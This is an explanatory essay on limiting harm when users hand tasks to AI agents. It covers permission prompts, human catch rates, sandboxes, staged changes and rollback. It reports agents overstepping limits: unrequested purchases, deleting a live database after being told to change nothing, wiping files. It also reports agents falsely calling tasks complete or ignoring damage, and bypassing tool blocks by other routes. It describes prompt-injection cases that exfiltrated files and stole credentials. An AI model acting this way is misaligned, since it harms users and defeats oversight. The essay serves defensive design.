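# Guarded delegation to AI agents: sandboxes, capability ceilings, validation and approval for users who can check little of the work

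## Delegating a task that one cannot check

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, such as running commands, sending emails or moving money. A chatbot asked about coach hire replies with a paragraph, while an agent can open the inbox, compare the quotes, fill in the booking form and pay. Many people who now give agents such tasks have neither the time nor the knowledge to check the work. Guarded delegation means handing over a task inside limits and checks that hold whether or not the user is watching. Because the agent will make mistakes and the user will miss some of them, the limits and checks are meant to keep the damage small.

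### From a request to a chain of actions

An agent consists of a language model, which is a program that produces text, and ordinary software around it that engineers call the harness. The harness gives the model a list of tools, carries out the calls it makes and returns the results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a loop in which the model infers a next step, uses a tool, observes the result and lets that result shape the following step. The loop runs until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it. An agent may take eighty actions in response to a one-sentence request.

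Zhu and Cai distinguish the model and the harness from the environment in which the agent acts (an inbox, a bank, a shared spreadsheet) and from the person who delegates. This distinction is useful because an action can be valid and still be wrong. A bank accepts a payment order if the account exists and the balance covers the sum, even if the club hired a different coach company.

The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by how much the user takes part, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It treats the user's role as a design decision separate from the agent's ability. Someone who delegates to save time will usually end up as an approver or an observer.

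### The club trip

Suppose, for example, that a volunteer organizing a club's day trip has email replies from sixty members. The volunteer asks an agent to read them, update the member list, pay the coach company its £400 deposit and email everyone the arrangements.

If some club members write that they want to come off the list, meaning the list for a trip, an agent might delete them from the club's membership records, along with their phone numbers. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 695 incidents from two public repositories, including a similar one in which a user asked the agent Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and lost a folder with about fifteen years of family photographs.

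The agent might also pay the deposit incorrectly. It could pay the full hire price, which is listed a few lines above the deposit on the same invoice, or a late email saying that the coach company has changed banks could be enough to make it pay the wrong payee. In one run in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), an agent acted on a similar email asking for a change of bank details. It did not find the sender in the staff spreadsheet, so it added a new row with the unverified account number.

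One member's reply mentions epilepsy, which only the trip leader was meant to read. The agent copies everybody's remarks into the circular, and sixty people read it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had their own email accounts, and one agent forwarded a message with medical and bank details still in it. Because the study was exploratory and the researchers were trying to make the agents fail, it shows that this can happen but not how often.

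The member with epilepsy had not asked an agent to do anything. Wang and colleagues report a similar case, in which an agent trying out a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore their place.

### What the agent inherits

For the club trip, the agent needs some emails, one spreadsheet and the means to make one payment. It often gets far more, because the easiest way to set up an agent is to let it act as the user. OpenClaw, the open-source agent software that Shapira and colleagues used, has access by default to every file, credential and service on a personal computer, so they ran it on separate machines. Commercial products also have broad access. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, the desktop app can use local files and apps directly, and plugins link it to email, calendars and shared drives.

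An agent that is given a user's access can also act with the user's authority. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked through a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. This is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed. It is the most common failure in the collection by Wang and colleagues, accounting for 261 of the 695 incidents. Their count covers only incidents that reached the press and the repositories, and some involve chatbots or image tools, so it doesn't measure how often agents overreach in daily use. In another case, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours.

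### Time, attention and expertise

Whether a user can simply look over what an agent did depends on their review capacity, which is how much of the agent's work they can check well given their time, attention and expertise. A user can lack any one of these even with enough of the other two.

The most obvious thing a user may lack for checking is time. A volunteer who has an agent make a list from sixty replies would need about as long to check the list against the replies as to make it by hand. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann et al., 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 24% said they did so rarely or never. One explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." The survey concerned chatbots and similar tools, which show the user the whole answer. Agents make the shortage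 of time worse because they produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). Agents may also not pause for review. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives this as one reason their failures can do more harm than a chatbot's, since people have fewer chances to step in.

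A user who has time to check the agent's work can still miss errors. Suppose the agent reads each reply correctly 99 times in 100, and its errors are independent. The chance that it reads all sixty correctly is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so nearly half of such errands contain at least one misread reply, and typically only one. If the agent improves to 999 in 1,000, the chance of a clean list rises to about 94%, and a conscientious volunteer would check about sixteen clean errands for every one with a mistake. Few people keep checking carefully when mistakes are that rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so very accurate output can take more effort to verify than less accurate output.

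Habit also reduces checking. Some of the respondents in the survey by Kelley and colleagues had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the tool. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. A detailed record of the agent's steps helps only partly. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people reading such a record missed small errors with large effects.

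A user with enough time and rest may still be unable to tell a right result from a wrong one. Checking means comparing what the agent did with what it should have done, which is impossible for a user who does not know what it should have done. Rereading an account number, for example, does not reveal whose account it is. In the survey, 11% of those who answered said they check when a result looks odd or contradicts what they know, but Kelley and colleagues note that errors the user cannot spot never trigger this check.

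Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, came close to testing whether reviewing AI work more carefully helps users catch its flaws. They gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI-written analyses of sales data, described in plain language with the code hidden. Every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes, participants had to restate its method in their own words, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Participants still caught none of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. In a second survey, with eighteen people, the researchers presented each step separately and offered alternatives to it. This helped with one fairly obvious flaw, but the results were otherwise uneven. Only some participants could tell when an alternative was better, and this ability was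 unrelated to how long they spent on a task.

The samples were small, and the subject was data analysis, which is fairly different from paying a coach company. Many of the missed flaws took no technical knowledge to spot, only marketing sense or ordinary critical thinking, which the participants presumably had. They seem to have failed to apply it in unfamiliar territory, which is hardly more reassuring for someone who delegates. The legal study *Governing AI Agents* (2025) treats the difficulty as one of many long-standing problems between people and those who act for them. These problems tend to grow when the person could not do the task alone, and even afterwards it can be hard to judge whether the agent did well.

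Expertise also varies within a single task. The volunteer knows the members and would probably notice at once if a founding member were missing from the list, but can't tell whether bank details are correct by looking at them. Spending more time on the list therefore adds some safety. Spending more time on the account number helps only if the volunteer phones the coach company, because that provides information from outside the agent's work.

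### Four outcomes

Whether a control is worth having depends on how it affects four things. A critical error is a mistake by the agent that would cause serious loss if it took effect, whether or not it does. Committed harm is damage that takes effect outside the agent's workspace despite all the controls. Task abandonment occurs when the user or the agent gives up on a delegated task before it is finished. Completion quality is how well the finished result matches what the user wanted.

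The club trip shows why a serious mistake is not always a disaster and a finished task is not always a success, though people easily assume otherwise.

| | The errand is finished | The errand is abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| A critical error is stopped | The agent prepares a payment to the wrong account. A check catches it, and the right payment goes out. | A check holds the payment. The volunteer cannot tell why and gives up: no money lost, no coach booked. |
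| A critical error takes effect | The list is up to date, the deposit paid and the email sent, with the medical note in it. | The agent deletes several members, then stops before it pays anyone. |

The agent makes a critical error in all four cells, but only the lower row contains committed harm. The lower-left cell is the awkward one because it looks like success to the volunteer. The agent's own report may not help, because Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system did not match the report. Completion quality can also be poor without any critical error. An email that gives the right date but omits where the coach will stop is a bad result, but hardly dangerous.

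The useful work a control blocks matters as much as the harm it prevents. In the club errand, blocking every payment, every email and every change to the member list would reduce committed harm to zero but make the agent useless. Zhu and Cai make the same point about asking the user to confirm each action, which can remove the value of delegating.

### The path from request to effect

A mistake harms nobody until it has travelled the whole way from the request to an effect in the world. Four controls sit along that path, in this order:

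request → capability ceiling → sandbox → independent validation → versioned approval → effect

A capability ceiling sets in advance a limit on what the agent may do in the task, for instance one payment of no more than £400 and no deletions. A sandbox isolates the agent while it works, so that it edits a copy of the member list and cannot reach the volunteer's other files. Independent validation has something other than that agent compare the new list with the sixty replies, or the account number with one from a source not given in the email. Versioned approval stops the agent until the volunteer approves the exact email and payment on the screen, and the approval lapses if either changes.

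Sandboxes, capability ceilings, validation and approval all depend on software or people outside the agent, and an instruction in the prompt cannot replace them. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent treats a prohibition in a prompt as a request to weigh against others, not as a boundary. In their example, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database after the founder had repeatedly told it to change nothing.

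Someone has to decide beforehand which actions an agent may take alone, which need human review first and which it may never take. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) requires accountable people to make that decision rather than leaving it to the agent while it runs. A firm with a security team can meet this requirement, but a volunteer using an agent to plan a club's day trip is unlikely to write a delegation policy. Much will then depend on the limits the product's maker has already set.

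## How many dangerous actions a human reviewer catches

Most agent products come with a permission prompt, which stops the agent before an action with outside consequences so the user can allow or refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most common safeguard for agents. A prompt stops a critical error only if the user refuses the action. Several research teams have shown people dangerous or faulty work and measured how often they stopped it.

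### One swapped prompt

The largest of these experiments comes from Anthropic and concerns Claude Code, its programming agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes it as part of the company's case for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

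Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The margin of error for a sample this size is about two percentage points either way. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain this decline, but hardly why five in six testers approved the command near the start.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and a low human score helped its case. The testers were not risking their own files, so they may have clicked faster than they otherwise would. The article also gives no group sizes for the 17% and the 5%, so the decline is less certain than the overall rate. Willison (2026), an independent developer commenting on the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, still finds it entirely believable that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not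 keep an agent safe.

The testers were developers, according to the caption of Anthropic's chart, which Willison also quotes, so they were better placed than most people to recognize a dangerous command. The volunteer organizing the club trip would probably not know what such a command does, but could easily understand "pay £400 to this account". The 13.6% is a poor guide to how non-experts handle payments and emails, but a better one to what happens when one bad request arrives among dozens of good ones.

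### What people approve in daily use

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate shows almost nothing about how many dangerous actions they miss, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a flawless reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. The swapped prompt is therefore the more useful test.

Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of single commands. The 39% rate suggests that users read plans, and that the low rate for commands has something to do with the commands themselves. A plan is a proposal about what the user wants, while a command usually arrives when the user is thinking about something else. Users may well reject plans out of taste, though, so the 39% rate doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step in one.

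*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, they approved the code in 42.4% of reviews, up from 27.9%, and asked for changes in 5.6%, down from 11.2%. Habit is one explanation, but the agents' code may also have improved. The reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which might reflect a growing backlog.

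Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through prompts that looked familiar and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. Even a correct refusal stops only one action. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the boundary.

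These problems predate agents. Hossain and colleagues point to older research on computer security, including a 2012 report by Felt and colleagues that few people read or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept consent dialogs more or less by reflex when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 findings on browser warnings were a little more hopeful, since how well a warning worked depended strongly on its design. Agents add another difficulty, because the reason to refuse an action may come from something the agent did several steps earlier. A request to send a harmless-looking file to an approved person is dangerous if the agent built that file from data the user wanted kept private.

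### When bad requests are common

People do better when bad requests come often and reviewing is their only task. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review requests from an agent that handled email, shared documents and purchasing. Each volunteer decided on twelve requests, six of them malicious. The twenty who saw a conventional prompt stopped 45% of the malicious requests, approving 66 of 120, and refused 10 of the 120 legitimate ones. Fuller displays reduced the number of malicious requests approved, but not to zero.

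*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a somewhat better rate. The 34 participants who were asked to approve the agent's actions as they came up stopped 142 of the 238 that overreached, or 60%.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how a check can fail. In the study, 36 people who knew some Python did six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent delivered one correct piece of code, one that failed the supplied tests, and one that passed them but broke a requirement. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

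Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), although in 65 of the 71 they made some effort to check beyond the compulsory tests. These extra checks were often the wrong ones, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not understand what it meant.

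In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The six self-described beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers resolved 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The defects were flaws in finished code, not dangerous actions awaiting permission, but the beginners' rate is probably optimistic for someone who can't read code at all.

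A visible failure made participants more careful, though apparently not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and some defects were far harder than others, so this is weak evidence at best.

### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied tasks closer to ordinary errands in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They recruited 22 adults through social media and word of mouth and built sixteen shopping, social media and video sites. Each site contained one dark pattern, a design that steers visitors into a choice they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data. Each participant did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on eight others by watching recordings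 of its work. Letting the video run counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

Overseers avoided more of the traps than people working alone did, with a simple average across the sixteen designs of about 85%, compared with 72%. The avoidance rate rose for ten designs, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. The paper's text reports fourteen improvements, but its rates show ten.

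Much of that gain seems to come from the agent. In an earlier phase without human overseers, Operator avoided eleven of the traps and stopped to ask the user at the other five. When people oversaw it, the avoidance rates on those eleven traps ranged from 91% to 100%. On the other five, the rates were 82%, 80%, 50%, 33% and 25%, an average of 54%. People working alone averaged 33% on the same five, so working with the agent still helped. The rate for each trap comes from only about eleven people.

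Overseeing the agent also narrowed what people looked at. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone, and several examined only the item the agent had picked. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent acted as it did. Participants often escaped a trap without identifying it, by ending the task when something seemed off, which was safe but left the task unfinished.

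| Study | Reviewers | What they had to stop | How often it came up | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A clearly dangerous command | Once per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 Python users | A silent defect in code | One task in three | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | A malicious request | Six requests in twelve | 45% |
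| Tang and colleagues, the five designs the agent left to the user | 22 adults | A manipulative web page | Every task | 54% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 34 participants | An overreaching action | Seven times per person | 60% |

The tasks differ too much for a clean comparison, and the kind of error surely matters as well as its frequency. Still, the lowest catch rate comes from the study in which the bad action was rarest, as one would expect given that inspectors generally have trouble spotting rare targets. Dangerous actions are probably even rarer in daily life. Despite its faults, Anthropic's experiment is the closest of the five to how people answer prompts in ordinary use.

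### A reviewer with a limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts the decline into a formula. Let ℓ be the number of reviews a person has done so far, and let C be their capacity, the number they can do before their attention starts to slip. The chance that they catch a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

Up to C reviews, the reviewer catches everything. Each review after that costs two percentage points, until the rate reaches a floor of 20%. For a reviewer with C = 25:

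- at 25 reviews, r = 1 − 0.02 · 0 = 1, so they catch every dangerous action
- at 50 reviews, r = 1 − 0.02 · 25 = 0.5, so they catch half
- at 65 reviews, r = 1 − 0.02 · 40 = 0.2, and the rate stays there however many more follow

A piece of software, which Turan calls a guard, can decide which actions reach the reviewer. It scores each action for risk, lets the low-scoring ones run and escalates the rest to the reviewer. If it escalates too few, dangerous actions run without anyone seeing them, but if it escalates too many, the reviewer tires and approves dangerous ones.

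Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, five of them dangerous and spread evenly through the session. If the guard escalates all 100, the reviewer's average catch rate is 55.6%, so they catch about 2.8 of the five. If the guard escalates only 50, including four of the dangerous ones, the average catch rate rises to 87% and the reviewer catches about 3.5, even though one dangerous action runs without review. This is why safety can be highest when the guard escalates only some actions. But if the 50 included less than about 64% of the dangerous actions, escalating all 100 would be safer.

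Turan simulated this on 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. With C = 25, the least danger got through when the guard escalated 64% of the actions. At that rate, 42% of the dangerous actions still went ahead, compared with 57% when the guard escalated everything. With C = 50, the best escalation rate was 72%, and 22% of the dangerous actions went ahead, compared with 39% with everything escalated. A single author decided which actions counted as dangerous. Three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately when they labeled the same actions.

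Turan's simulation involved no human reviewers. Turan acknowledges that the peak follows from the assumed shape of the curve, and that it is optimistic to assume a fresh reviewer catches everything. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous actions early in a session, which is less than Turan's simulated reviewer catches when exhausted.

This version of the example uses the measured rates, 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. The split is crude, since Anthropic does not define "early" exactly. The reviewer now catches an average of 0.55 of the five dangerous actions when all 100 actions are escalated, and 0.68 when only the chosen 50 are. Escalating fewer actions still works better, but more than four of the five dangerous ones get through either way. Fewer prompts would therefore save the reviewer a good deal of time but prevent very little additional harm.

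The level could be higher for prompts that people understand better than commands. The flat stretch before C is also doubtful if one correct task is enough to relax a reviewer, as the small result from Dissanayake and colleagues suggests.

### Who takes the blame

If reviewers catch so little, requiring a person to approve each action may do more to settle who is at fault than to prevent harm. Passi and Singh make this argument in *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, 2026) and warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. They quote OpenAI's announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, in which the company told users "you're always in control", as an example of the attitude they object to.

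Passi and Singh argue that to oversee an agent effectively, a user must know what it can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene before the damage is done. In the products they have observed, developers tend to give users a way to intervene but neglect the knowledge and visibility users need to tell when they should. A confirmation button is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. In one case they cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. To check the answer by following the agents' steps, a user would have had to read about as much text as a research paper contains.

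Mitchell and colleagues agree that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, and they add that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who mostly approve actions get little practice at the work itself and lose track of what is going on, so they are least prepared in the rare cases when they need to step in. The agent may then get worse too. If its developers treat approvals as a sign of success when training the next version, they can end up favoring confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

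Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize steps in a plan already under way. The experiments partly support both sides. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after they had seen their first-round results. People can evidently improve, although practice with the tasks may account for some of the gain. But ordinary users get no such feedback, and someone who approves a bad action may not find out for weeks, if at all.

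The short-run part of this critique looks solid, because the measured catch rates are low and Anthropic's fell within a single session. The claim that overseers lose their skills over the long run has weaker support, since much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from self-reports and studies of other kinds of AI use, such as essay writing. Neither paper proposes removing human oversight. Passi and Singh want agent builders and the organizations that deploy agents to share the responsibility, by designing work that people can inspect and giving reviewers the time and authority to act. The club volunteer has no such organization, so the responsibility falls to the builder.

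### Planted errors and a budget for attention

An organization can measure how much work its human reviewers can handle and budget for it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes one way to do this. The organization would set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period, and track measures such as how long reviewers spend on each decision and how often they overrule the agent. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system would slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

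The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors. Reid and colleagues recommend adding known-bad outputs to the stream of approvals and counting how many the reviewers catch. Past cases can also be used, if someone first takes enough time to work out the right answers and then compares them with what reviewers catch under a normal load. Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting errors, which they call canaries, and suggest that a missed canary should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a score may stop measuring what it was meant to once people know about it.

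Measuring one reviewer's catch rate also takes a lot of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 3 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. But planting many errors makes bad requests common, and the studies above suggest that people catch a larger share of bad requests when they see them frequently, so the measured rate would be higher than the reviewer's usual rate. A firm with a dozen reviewers could plant errors sparingly and pool the results, but someone who uses an agent twice a month could not.

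The maker of the agent can run a planted-error test for users by testing many people once each. Anthropic's experiment was in effect such a test, with one error for each of 1,053 people. A budget that keeps every user below 50 prompts might hold the catch rate near 17% rather than 5%, but 17% is still too low to rely on. Anthropic responded by making the automated check the default for most decisions, but it still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when the stakes are high, as with changes to live systems.

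## Sandboxing and staged changes

A permission prompt protects users only as well as they read it, but a sandbox works whether or not anyone is paying attention. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, argues that people most often lose control of an agent by confusing instructions, which only advise it, with the limits that software enforces.

### Four layers

A sandbox usually combines four limits. For an agent working on someone's own computer, they look roughly like this:

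| Layer | What goes in | What it refuses | Error it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The folder the user chose for the task | Changes anywhere else, and often reading anywhere else | The agent deletes or overwrites the wrong folder |
| Network | A list of approved addresses | Connections to any other address | The agent sends private data to a stranger |
| Processes | Every program the agent starts | Anything the agent itself may not do | A harmless-looking command sets off a harmful one |
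| Credentials | A temporary key with narrow powers | The user's real passwords and keys | The agent uses a whole account for a small job |

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the file limits in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. On the user's disk, that code can access only a folder the user picks and Claude's own settings folder. The user's folder can be read-only, readable and writable, or readable and writable with deletion blocked. Blocking deletion would presumably have saved the family photographs that a Cowork user lost in a desktop clean-up.

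Some files need protection even inside the chosen folder. An agent's settings files can contain commands that run outside the sandbox, so NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends that only the user edit them, by hand.

A proxy (a program outside the sandbox) checks each network address the agent tries to reach against the approved list. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced sandboxing for Claude Code, argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

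Data can leak even through an approved address. An outside party showed Anthropic that a file in a Cowork user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to Anthropic's own file service, under the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the approved list. It now rejects every key except the one issued for the session.

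The process layer exists because agents often run commands that start other programs, which may start more. The harness can inspect the command but not the programs that follow. NVIDIA therefore wants the operating system to enforce the limits, since it can apply them to every program in the chain.

Real credentials are safest when the agent never holds them. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent instead has a limited credential that works only with a proxy. When the agent submits code, the proxy checks that the code is going to the agreed place and then attaches the real credential.

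In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step was to copy the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the model had no basis for flagging it, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft. An employee of an AI company fell for this, so a club volunteer could too, by pasting in steps from a helpful-looking email.

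### Working on a copy

A sandbox keeps an agent inside one folder, but the agent can still ruin the files there. Staging protects those files by having the agent edit a draft copy. Software then collects the differences between the copy and the original, and a separate step applies the changes if someone accepts them and discards them otherwise. The agent must not control that step, or it could accept its own changes.

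Staging also reduces what the user has to read. Suppose the agent works through the sixty replies and the software lists 57 changed rows and three deleted ones. A volunteer who expected no deletions will probably notice them. But a "yes" that the agent recorded as a "no" looks like any other changed row, and a reply that the agent skipped doesn't appear in the list of differences.

### Undoing and compensating

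Software can undo a change to a file if it kept the earlier version, but it can't undo an email that has been delivered. *Cordon* (2026), a design that treats an agent's work as a series of transactions, distinguishes local changes, which a system can roll back, from outside effects, which it has to delay, audit or compensate for.

Compensation means taking a further action to offset an earlier one, such as asking for a refund or sending a correction. *POLAR* (2026) traces the idea to database work by Garcia-Molina and Salem in 1987. Compensation is weaker than undoing. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that it is a separate operation that needs its own permissions, can fail, and may not reverse every consequence. If the volunteer's £400 goes to the wrong account, someone has to persuade the recipient or the bank to return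 it. A second email asking members to delete the first does not make them forget that somebody has epilepsy. Similarly, *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that restoring a file does not prove that nobody saw its contents.

Some designs build an undo into each tool. In *CoAgent* (2026), a tool saves whatever it would need to reverse its action before acting, and keeps a script that restores the old state. Before deleting a database, for example, it would save a copy. No script can undo an external email or a payment, so the system holds those actions back until the agents whose work comes earlier in the order have finished.

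*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. Its system holds back irreversible effects, and others that can wait, until the whole group of steps is ready and no earlier conflicting work, such as another agent's, can still arrive. If the work fails, the system drops the effects it has not yet released and compensates for the rest where it can. In the paper's tests, this kept irreversible actions from taking effect early, provided that the system had correctly classified them as irreversible.

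Retries can also cause harm. If a payment request returns an error, the money may have moved anyway, and an agent that tries again may pay twice. Rolling an agent back to an earlier snapshot carries the same risk, because the agent may resend an email. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, lists duplicate effects among the typical failures. It also found that only 27 of the 435 works it classified had any rollback mechanism.

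### 290 reports of file damage

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied how agents damage files and then built a file system to limit the damage. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without permission prompts. The researchers collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, 205 of them from issue pages on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of the 290, 158 described harm that had happened, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a flaw without showing harm. The agents were coding agents, so their users were mostly developers.

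Among the 207 incidents and attacks, overwriting was the most common operation (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaks of secrets (17%). A setting that only blocks deletion would therefore miss the largest group. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder, which an enforced limit on file access could have prevented.

Where the agent's reaction was known, it recognized the damage in only 21% of cases. In 68% it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to reverse. People are probably more likely to post about a lost drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so the share of permanent losses in everyday use may well be lower. But victims can't report leaks they never notice, which biases the figure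 in the opposite direction.

The causes overlap, so the counts add up to more than 290:

- The model contributed to 168 reports. In 130 it took a wrong action, and in 56 it did not follow instructions. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory, which is what that symbol normally stands for.
- The harness contributed to 218. In 77, the agent got around a block on one of its built-in tools by running an ordinary command that did the same thing. In 52, a filter judged the wording of a command instead of its effect. In 41, the sandbox fitted the work badly.
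- The user contributed to 105, usually by approving everything automatically (80). In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do.

The count for the harness is high partly because of the sample, since most reports of a flaw that caused no harm are presumably about the harness. Zhong and colleagues labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label most of the reports and reviewed its output themselves.

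The YoloFS file system sits between the agent and the real disk. For each file name, it records whether the agent should see the original, a changed copy or nothing. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS copies it and applies the edit to the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks the name as absent and leaves the original alone. After every command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to any earlier snapshot. At the end, the user sees the net changes, and only the user can commit or discard them.

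Reading a secret can't be undone, so when a program tries to read a file in a protected place, YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user about that file by name. The user can allow or refuse the read once, or set a rule for future reads. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS blocks the read.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on eleven small projects in which a routine command, such as a code formatter, secretly destroyed files. They ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS, and three other coding agents without it.

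| Agent | Result on the eleven tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | The agent reversed the damage in 8, and YoloFS held it for the user's review in 3 |
| Claude Code | Damage in 10, asked the user in 1 |
| Copilot | Damage in 10, asked the user in 1 |
| Gemini | Damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 |
| Codex | Asked to run the command outside its sandbox in all 11, without showing what it would do |

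YoloFS kept the damage off the real disk in all eleven tasks, which is a large improvement. But in the three tasks where the agent did not reverse the damage, it had judged the damage to be normal. In one, an installation script replaced a project's settings and passwords with defaults, which the agent considered expected. The user's review is then the only protection left, and the test did not include any people. A developer might spot the overwritten settings in a list of changed files, but someone who does not know what a settings file is for would probably accept the changes.

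The agent in this design also judges its own command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) instead has a separate model review what each command did in a trial run before the changes take effect. Of the seven systems compared, the one with the separate reviewer had the lowest rate of harmful outcomes on two test sets, one of which extends the YoloFS tasks.

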